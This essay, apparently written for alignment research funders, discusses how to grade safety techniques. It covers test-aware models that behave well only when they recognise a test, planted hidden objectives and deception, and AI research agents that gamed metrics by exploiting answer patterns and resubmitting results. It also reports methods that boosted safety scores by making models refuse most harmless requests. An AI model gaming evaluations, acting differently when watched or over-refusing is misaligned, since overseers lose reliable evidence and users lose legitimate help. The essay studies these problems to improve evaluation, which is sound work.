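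For monitors that read a model's internal activity to flag deception, the evidence supports level 5 at most, because developers are sure whether a model is deceiving mainly when they have trained it to deceive. Some developers already run monitors that read internal activity on models in use, but that alone doesn't justify level 7, since it doesn't show that the monitors catch anything. Level 7 may be fair for a monitor that flags people asking how to build weapons, because reviewers can read a sample of conversations and count how many it missed.

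Level 3 seems about right for the second class. A team building a probe needs labelled examples of lies, and it can't label lies that nobody recognises, so it has to use lies that people can check and hope the probe also works on the others. At level 7 of the difficulty scale, models also alter their internal processes to avoid detection.

Debate between models is meant to help a judge find the right answer to a question that the judge could not settle alone. Researchers have staged debates in front of judges who lacked information that the debaters had, and in some of these experiments the judges did better than without a debate. This evidence puts debate at roughly level 4. No leading developer is known to depend on debate to supervise a product.

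For the second class, the grade falls only to about 3, because the experiments already include part of the problem, a judge who cannot check the answer. They do not include debaters far more capable than the judge, or two debaters who would both gain from hiding the same thing.

| Technique | Today's models, checkable work | Models whose work people cannot judge | What holds back the second grade |
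|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 9 | 2 | Raters who can recognise a good answer |
| Internal monitors, for deception | 5 | 3 | Evidence that probes work on lies nobody can label |
| Debate | 4 | 3 | Evidence that judges can cope with far abler debaters |

Preference training ranks first among the techniques for today's products and last for the harder case. A funder who used only the grades for today's products would therefore favour the technique with the weakest evidence for the harder case.

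If we interpret a steep fall as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do, preference training needs new fundamental research before it can handle the second class. Debate's nearly flat line is less encouraging than it looks. Its first grade is low partly because developers have easier ways to supervise work that people can check, so they have had little reason to develop debate further.

### An operational environment that does not exist yet

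One objection to the second column is that nobody can test a technique on models that don't exist. Mankins's liquid-droplet radiator also needed an environment that no laboratory could reproduce, but engineers knew which conditions in space mattered and could send a prototype there. Alignment researchers don't yet know which features of future models will matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A relevant environment designed today could therefore lack the feature that would make a technique fail.

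The objection has a second part, which already applies to today's models. NASA's levels all depend on the fact that a fuel cell works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave well because it has recognised that it is in a test. By late 2026, developers and outside testers were finding that leading models often showed signs of recognising tests. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that this may be more common than it believes. *AGI Safety* goes further and says that, with current techniques, nobody can tell whether a capable model is aligned or is behaving well while it waits for an opportunity.

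An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. A model with such a goal behaves well in every test it recognises and misbehaves in 40% of the rest. A model without one always passes. If *r* is the share of tests that the harmful model recognises, its chance of passing ten independent tests in a row is (1 − 0.4(1 − *r*))¹⁰.

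| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a harmful model passes all ten | Chance that a model which passed all ten is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 66% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Ten passes almost rule out a hidden goal if the model recognises none of the tests, but they lower its probability only from 20% to 14% if the model recognises nine in ten. The test results are the same in both cases, so an assessor who doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises can't tell how strong the evidence is.

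Good behaviour in real use has a similar weakness, since a model may do no harm simply because it lacks the ability. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed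 it, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

If METR is right, the low risk should not raise the readiness level of Anthropic's alignment techniques. The same techniques could leave a more capable model dangerous. Before counting a year without incidents as evidence for level 9, an assessor should ask what would have happened without the technique. Developers can sometimes find out by testing a version of the model that lacks it. If that version is just as harmless, the absence of incidents is evidence about the model's abilities, and the technique's level should stay the same.

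### What staged tests can still show

Researchers can work around part of the problem by building models with known flaws. They might train a model to lie about certain subjects, then check whether a technique detects the lies or stops the model from lying. Since they planted the flaw, they know the right answer and can count what the technique misses.

Failing such a test is strong evidence against a technique. If it can't remove a deception that researchers planted, there is little reason to expect it to remove one that arose by itself. Passing is weaker evidence in its favour, because a planted flaw may be cruder and easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Anthropic seems to weigh its own evidence this way. It claims overall that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely" in its models, but when it considers only its experience with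 training designed to produce bad behaviour, it concludes that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

Other tests don't rely on the model's cooperation. Developers can test whether a restricted environment can contain a model by training the model to escape from it. *AGI Safety* argues that this is easier than judging whether the model wants to escape, because training pushes it to use whatever ability it has. The textbook allows for exceptions, since a model might avoid trying the actions that training would reward.

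Researchers can partly simulate the inability to judge a model's work before superhuman models exist. Non-experts could train a model by rating its answers to medical questions, while doctors who take no part in the training check whether the answers become more accurate. If the ratings rise but accuracy doesn't, preference training has failed in the way its critics predict. A good result would justify raising preference training's second grade above 2.

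None of these tests takes place in the operational environment, so a technique meant for models that don't exist yet should get no higher than level 6, however good its results. Funders could apply this as another cap, much as RAIL limits uncertified projects to 7. If researchers can't reproduce the condition that determines whether the technique works, the cap should be 4, because levels 5 and 6 both require a relevant environment. For debate, researchers can already hide information from the judge, but they don't yet have debaters far more capable than any person. Whether that caps debate at 4 or 6 depends on how much the size of the gap between debater and judge affects its success, which experiments with weaker judges could begin to measure.

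At level 8 of the difficulty scale, dangerous behaviour appears too quickly for anyone to respond, or only after deployment, and experiments are either useless or unsafe. A technique could then pass every staged test and still fail the first time it mattered. Readiness levels don't measure how likely this is, so a funder who takes the possibility seriously should keep part of the budget for research that would score badly on the readiness scale.

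## Choosing leading indicators and checking that they mean something

A readiness level leaves out the odds that a technique will get any further, so funders need leading indicators to estimate them. How much an indicator is worth depends on its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(indicator appears, if the agenda will succeed) / P(indicator appears, if the agenda will fail)

A funder who sees an indicator multiplies the earlier odds of success by the ratio of the indicator's frequency among successful agendas to its frequency among failed ones. Suppose one agenda in ten succeeds, so the odds are 1 to 9. An indicator that appears in 60% of successes and 10% of failures has a ratio of 6. Seeing it changes the odds to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. An indicator that appears in 90% of successes and 80% of failures has a ratio of only 1.125, so seeing it raises the probability from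 10% to 11%, even though nearly every success has it.

If nearly every agenda passes an indicator, a pass is almost no evidence that an agenda will succeed, whatever the indicator measures. Suppose 95% of agendas pass and 10% will succeed. Even if every successful agenda passes, a pass raises the probability of success only from 10% to 10.5% (0.10/0.95). The indicator can still catch the few agendas that fail it, but it can't help a funder choose among the rest.

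Nobody knows the true ratios for alignment research, because too few agendas have run their course. Funders have to guess, and they first have to decide what counts as success, such as reaching level 7 on a named class of models within five years. Guessing is still useful because it makes them ask how often a doomed agenda would pass the same test. (They also can't simply multiply the ratios of several indicators together if the indicators overlap.)

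### Performance gap recovered

Scalable oversight is a good field for trying this out, because it has a popular numerical indicator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger "student" model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the difference that the student makes up:

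PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the bad labels did no harm.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show the size of the gap. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student 61.5 and the strong ceiling 62, PGR is 0.75, the same as if the student had gained 15 points of a 20-point gap. A one-point error in the student's score would change PGR by 0.05 with the 20-point gap and by 0.5 with the 2-point gap, so researchers should publish all three scores. PGR also requires correct answers, so nobody can calculate it for the situation it is supposed to represent, where people can't tell which answers are correct.

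In the 2023 experiments, which used models from the GPT-4 family, students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. An indicator that only checks whether the student beats its supervisor would therefore pass almost every time. PGR varied much more. On 22 language tasks, it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it was about 0.25, but it rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers. PGR was only about 0.1 on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers align their products. Burns and colleagues concluded that training from human preferences would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

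Researchers were still using PGR in 2025, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The biggest jump in PGR came in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and share their findings. On a set of chat preferences, two of the human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

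The agents' methods worked less reliably on other tasks and models. The best one also worked on maths and coding problems, but another worked on maths and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that their way of getting the model's own judgements was too crude, and that the method itself may be fine. Either way, a PGR near 1 on small models was weak evidence that a method would improve a real product.

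In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, turned agents loose on ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. An earlier agent, described by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already reduced a few such failures. Chen and colleagues gave each failure to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, which tried to fix it in a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Their score has the same form as PGR:

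share of gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports results ranging from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

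In a further experiment that came closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and Anthropic's training has many aims that the audit does not cover.

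### Eight indicators and how they mislead

A technique should first *beat a simple baseline* on a task that someone needs done. Evaluators can measure this by asking the people who would use the result what they would use otherwise, then giving that alternative the same data, computing power and tuning. A technique that can't win this comparison is a poor candidate for scaling. A win can mislead if one side had more time or more chances to improve. Wen and colleagues' agents worked for 800 hours in total, while the researchers spent seven days tuning, so some of the agents' lead may come from the extra searching. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. The 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea but couldn't revise it after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct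 comparison.

*Finding a planted flaw* is harder to do by luck. Outsiders plant flaws in some models and leave others clean, without telling the team what to look for, then count the flaws found and the false alarms. In an oversight experiment the flaw could be a subtle bug that reviewers with AI assistance have to find in a long program. The clean cases are essential, because otherwise a team could get full marks by calling everything flawed. If there are twenty equally likely flaws, a team that guesses will name the right one 5% of the time, so a run of correct answers can have a high likelihood ratio. As in other staged tests, though, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. (Interpretability researchers have already run auditing tests of this sort.)

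A *trend that holds as models grow* is directly relevant to whether a technique will work on future models. Seeing one requires at least three model sizes, and the result can depend on the task. In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with the size of the student on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that it fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. A funder who looked only at the language tasks would have been too optimistic. The range of sizes also matters. Burns and colleagues' models differed by a factor of about ten million in training compute, whereas the largest step in the 2026 study was a 4.7-fold increase in parameters. Even a long trend can break if a new ability appears suddenly.

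To test whether a technique *survives attack*, a funder can give skilled outsiders a full description of it, a budget and a prize for breaking it. The funder should record how much effort they needed, since "nobody broke it" may only mean that nobody tried very hard. Automated attacks are cheaper but not enough on their own. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that people often come up with simple attacks that automated ones miss.

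Funders should also have people try to game the indicator itself. Wen and colleagues' agents noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so they could score well without using the supervisor. On coding problems, they ran the code instead. They also changed single answers and resubmitted them to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about the research group Arcadia Impact's own experiments, describes a researcher who knew the task well but missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. In another of the group's runs, the metric immediately reached its maximum, so it could no longer distinguish good methods from better ones.

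*Falling cost per unit of result* shows that a technique is becoming practical, but only if the cost includes checking the results. Hourly rates can be misleading. Chen and colleagues estimate that each of their agents costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But a full run used five agents for up to 48 hours, which comes to $960, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at a cost of about $130. All these figures leave out the cost of the computers that ran the experiments and the time people would need to check the methods. Costs also fall when AI gets cheaper in general, even if the agenda has made no progress.

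*Independent replication* means that another team gets the same result with its own code and, ideally, a different model. This makes it less likely that the original result came from a bug, luck or a quirk of one dataset. Rerunning the original team's code is a much weaker check. Separate teams can still share a mistake, and using AI agents makes that more likely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents with the same weights and training data produce correlated research. If ten copies of one model get the same result, that could be little more evidence than one copy getting it.

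*Adoption in production* is some evidence in a technique's favor, because developers have information that outsiders don't and they bear the expense and delay of using the technique. A funder can count the developers still using it after a year and ask them what gets worse when they switch it off. But developers also adopt techniques that make products more pleasant or protect the company's reputation. Preference training would pass this test easily, even though it gets a low grade for models whose work people can't judge. A technique meant for future models may have no use in today's products, so lack of adoption is weak evidence against it.

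The last indicator is *correct predictions made in advance*. Before an experiment, the team and a group of outsiders each write down what they expect and how confident they are. If the team is repeatedly right where the outsiders are wrong, it probably understands something they don't, and that understanding may still hold for models nobody can test yet. Safe predictions are not evidence of this, and neither are correct ones picked afterwards from a long list. The 2026 weak-to-strong work did badly by this standard, although its scores rose sharply. Wen and colleagues missed the tricks, and had also expected many of the successful directions to fail. Chen and colleagues made their agents write up each method before seeing its result, which stops the agents from inventing a justification afterwards, but the write-ups don't forecast the score.

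### Papers, citations and demonstrations

Paper counts are a weak signal because agendas that will fail produce papers too. A team can publish for years about small models before anyone learns whether its technique works on large ones. Citations depend heavily on how many people work in an area and on who wrote the paper. Ren, Basart and colleagues argue in *Safetywashing* (2024) that people tend to label anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work, even when it would otherwise pass for ordinary research on making models more capable.

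Demonstrations are riskier than papers because they are more persuasive, and a striking one is often the best of many attempts. If a team tries 150 equally useless methods and measures each with some random error, the best will appear to beat the average by about 2.6 standard errors. The agents in the August study produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best one inflates its score, which is one reason to test it on new benchmarks.

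Some agents exploited this luck deliberately. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

### Failures that nobody can measure

A high score on one benchmark can poorly predict scores even on other benchmarks for the same failure. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for one test of prompt injection, in which a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test and 69% on one the agents hadn't seen, but 2% on another and −12% on a third. They then gave three teams one jailbreak benchmark each. On the benchmarks they had not been optimised for, the winning methods did almost no better on average than the untrained model.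 Some methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything, and in the worst case it complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Optimising several benchmarks together worked better, but only up to a point. The researchers used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, to check methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour.

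| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated bad methods from decent ones but hardly distinguished decent methods from the best. For deception, a method with a slightly positive benchmark score was worse than no training. The audits covered only four methods for each of two failures, so they could have missed small gains near the top. Still, a funder should be wary of paying much more for a team that scores 80% on a benchmark than for one that scores 60%.

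All this evidence concerns failures that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their experiments were also short, with about 30 minutes of training per method, while some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot safely put a dangerous AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Researchers then have to judge how much these tests reveal about what the system would do in that position, and Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. Training agents to win human approval could make this worse, because the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers are least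 likely to notice. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, good scores on tests for measurable failures would appear about as often whether or not hidden failures remained, so their likelihood ratio as evidence about hidden failures would be close to 1.

One reason for more optimism is that failures may share causes, so training a model not to lie about facts people can check may also make it more honest about facts they can't. Researchers could test this by hiding an entire failure from the agents, not just a benchmark. The agents would fix nine failures, and the researchers would then measure a tenth that the agents had never heard of. If the tenth became less severe too, there would be some reason to hope that the fixes also reduce failures nobody has thought of. It might also get worse, since fixing one failure sometimes aggravates another. The test would be imperfect because the tenth failure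 has to be one that someone can already measure, but it would be more informative than another few points on a familiar benchmark.

New tests may be a better use of money than more attempts to pass the old ones. Agents can now run hundreds of experiments cheaply once someone supplies a good metric. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and expects this design work to be automated separately from running the experiments.

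### What better models would deliver anyway

Even a well-designed indicator can improve for reasons unrelated to the agenda. AI models get more capable every year, and many safety scores rise with them. To measure this effect, Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on a dozen ordinary tests, then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

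| Benchmark | What researchers use it for | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| GCG | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

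"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly tracked capability, including both oversight datasets, QuALITY and GPQA. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages and GPQA consists of hard science questions, so a model that gets better at reading or learns more science will score higher even if the oversight method hasn't improved.

Researchers can still use a benchmark that correlates highly with capability to compare two methods on the same model, where capability is held constant. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to stop limiting a benchmark to such comparisons once it becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good; a score based on coin flips would have no correlation with capability.

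The correction is to run every new model both with and without the technique. Here is an example with invented scores out of 100:

| | Without the technique | With the technique | Gain from the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Next year's model | 72 | 74 | 2 |

A team could truthfully report that its score had risen from 60 to 74 in a year, even though next year's model would have scored 72 without the technique. The technique's contribution has fallen from 10 points to 2, or from 25% of the remaining gap to 7%. Unless something about the new model explains the drop, a funder should take it as a sign that general progress is solving the problem and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

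The same comparison can also show that an agenda is useful even when it seems to be making no progress. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were more sycophantic, so a technique that kept sycophancy constant from one model to the next would have been useful. Those correlations come from 2024 models and may have changed since. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that developers keep checking old benchmarks as training methods change.

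PGR corrects for some of this because the ceiling moves with the model. If a better model raises the ceiling from 80 to 90 while the student stays at 75, PGR falls from 0.75 to 0.5. But a more capable student may also recover more of the gap because it already knows the task from its original training. Burns and colleagues say this may make their experiments too easy, since their models had learned from text by people who could do the tasks, and a superhuman model would have no such examples. A new oversight method should therefore have to beat plain training on the weak labels, using the same pair of models. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* goes further and calls for realistic problems on which models do no better, or even do worse, as they grow. If a technique raised scores on those problems, general progress would be an unlikely explanation.

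## Interpretability from 2022 to 2026: milestones, forecasts and changes of course

The history of interpretability is a good test case for these indicators. In 2023 and 2024, leading AI laboratories put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, an interpretability technique, after very promising early results. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave the technique lower priority, and by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. Other parts of the agenda have lasted, and Anthropic uses some of them to audit and monitor its models.

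### Why laboratories scaled sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each number, the output of one "neuron", would stand for one concept, but many didn't. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. In 2022 Anthropic researchers built tiny networks that did this, as long as each concept came up only rarely.

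A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights (W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂) to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

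The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that minimising this loss will yield features that match the concepts the network itself uses, although the formula does not directly reward this. They check by reading the texts that activate each feature.

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers used an SAE to split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features, which were much easier to understand than the neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, published in January 2024, reported results from models with billions of parameters, including features that responded to the same concept in many languages. Google DeepMind made scaling SAEs one of its interpretability team's two main goals. In May 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet,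 a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge repeatedly.

SAEs also worked on InceptionV1, an image model. Earlier researchers had found neurons in it that detect curves at particular angles, but some angles seemed to have no detector. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes SAE features that filled some of these gaps. This is better evidence than a feature that merely makes sense to a reader, because researchers knew about the gaps beforehand.

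### The indicators in 2024

By the middle of 2024, SAEs had produced readable features in models ranging from tiny to commercial, and several laboratories had obtained broadly similar results. Newer designs also kept reducing the reconstruction error. But most of this could have happened even if SAEs had not found the network's own concepts, because any method that groups similar activations together will produce some groups that people can name.

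Anthropic had already run into this problem when its researchers tried SAEs on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The features they found mostly matched different ways of drawing a digit, but they saw no clear sign that these were the network's "true features" and not just clusters of similar images. They had hoped to see the reconstruction error fall steeply and then level off once the SAE had enough features, but they never saw this. Anthropic said the same weakness affected its work on language models, where the features were interpretable but there was no clear evidence that they were the true ones or that the SAE had found them all. The researchers also warned that their examples were not a random sample, because they had deliberately searched for safety-relevant features.

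The usual reconstruction scores were too flattering as well. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs into a language model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A popular score hid this by comparing the SAE with deleting the activations altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with activations deleted − loss with SAE) / (loss with activations deleted − original loss)

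Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.3 and the loss with the activations deleted is 12. The SAE recovers 97% of the loss, even though an increase from 2.0 to 2.3 could undo most of an expensive training run. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that he basically agreed and that the score gave misleadingly high numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought SAEs could be useful anyway but said that nobody really knew how to evaluate their quality.

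Three indicators were largely missing: a win over a simple baseline on a useful task, a blind search for a planted flaw, and correct predictions made in advance. A few studies had applied SAEs to practical problems, such as removing bias from a classifier, but each examined a single example in detail, and some used much weaker baselines than others.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic and a critic of hand-picked examples in interpretability, published ten forecasts about Anthropic's next SAE paper before it came out in May 2024. He gave probabilities of 80% to 99% to three kinds of demonstration, such as showing that some features made sense to people. He gave 5% to 25% to seven results that would be more useful, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with existing methods. He later judged that the paper included all three demonstrations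 and none of the seven more useful results.

In Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), the paper gets 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and loses *p* points for each thing it did not do, where *p* is Casper's probability. The total is therefore the number of results achieved minus the sum of the probabilities:

score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

If Casper's probabilities were right, the expected score was zero, so the paper fell short of his expectations by only about three quarters of a result. If the seven unlikely results were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. His forecasts were better than the score suggests, because everything he rated above 50% happened and nothing he rated below 50% did. A funder who read them before the paper appeared would have known to expect good demonstrations and little practical use. But there were only ten forecasts,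 all about one paper, and Casper also judged the results.

### SAEs against simpler methods

The missing comparisons were published in early 2025, and SAEs did badly in most of them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on a model's raw activations with probes trained on its SAE features, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about text. They chose conditions where readable features ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

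SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but any method will win occasionally if there are enough datasets. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods would help, and couldn't find a way of doing so that consistently improved the results. Simple methods without SAEs also gave similar results for spotting bad labels and spurious correlations, where SAEs had looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as substantially more negative than those the researchers had posted a few months earlier, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

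In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested how well SAEs can detect concepts in text and steer a model, which means changing its activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. They used two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detecting concepts | Steering |
|---|---|---|
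| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | not the best method | 0.89 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.17 |

"Difference in means" is a very simple method that takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. SAEs may have steered poorly partly because of how the researchers chose features. Later in 2025, Arad and colleagues found that steering with SAEs improved two- to threefold when they picked features by their effect on the model's output. Good results with SAEs were therefore possible, but only with an extra selection step that prompting doesn't need.

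Google DeepMind's team ran its own test of SAEs on a safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which just take a weighted sum of the activations, on requests unlike those in the training data. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar requests. The linear probes performed very well and needed little compute.

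The team had other reasons besides that experiment for giving SAEs lower priority. SAEs had done poorly at unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model. They also had a growing list of known defects, including missing some concepts, and their few successes on practical tasks looked rather contrived.

Later experiments help explain why the early scores looked so good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data made from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The exact percentages may depend on how the data were made, but the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features. Another group trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which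 had learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often did not indicate whether an SAE had captured anything a model had learned.

### Blind audits

The best results for interpretability came from a different kind of test, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. For example, the model had learned that reward models supposedly give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong.

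Four teams investigated the model without knowing its planted objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Lucky guesses are very unlikely in a test like this, so the three successes are strong evidence that the extra access helped. But because those teams could also search the training data, the test doesn't show how much SAEs contributed. It also can't provide a success rate, since it covered only one model with one planted objective.

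Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) says that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, including hidden goals, but that someone who already knows what to look for should build a dataset and use a simpler method.

An audit of a commercial model earlier that year supports the second half of this advice. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team used one contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted that direction, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Google DeepMind points out that SAEs did not beat this simple method, despite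 years of effort.

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also led the critical study of SAE probes.

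Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also train on reconstruction, the measure that had been misleading for SAEs, but their inventors tested them in audits too. In these audits, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with NLAs did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which all three winning teams in 2025 had been able to search. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

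Those checks matter because an NLA can make things up. The critical essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that users can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts they are trying to monitor.

Diff Mining, another method from May 2026, compares a model before and after extra training and extracts the words that best reveal what changed. According to the abstract on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the method found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted in some models, without guidance on where to look. A method that misses up to two thirds of the biases would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee, but funders can see how often it succeeds.

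### Amodei's goal for 2027

A month after the first blind audit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a forecast that is much harder to score than Casper's. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) set the company the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

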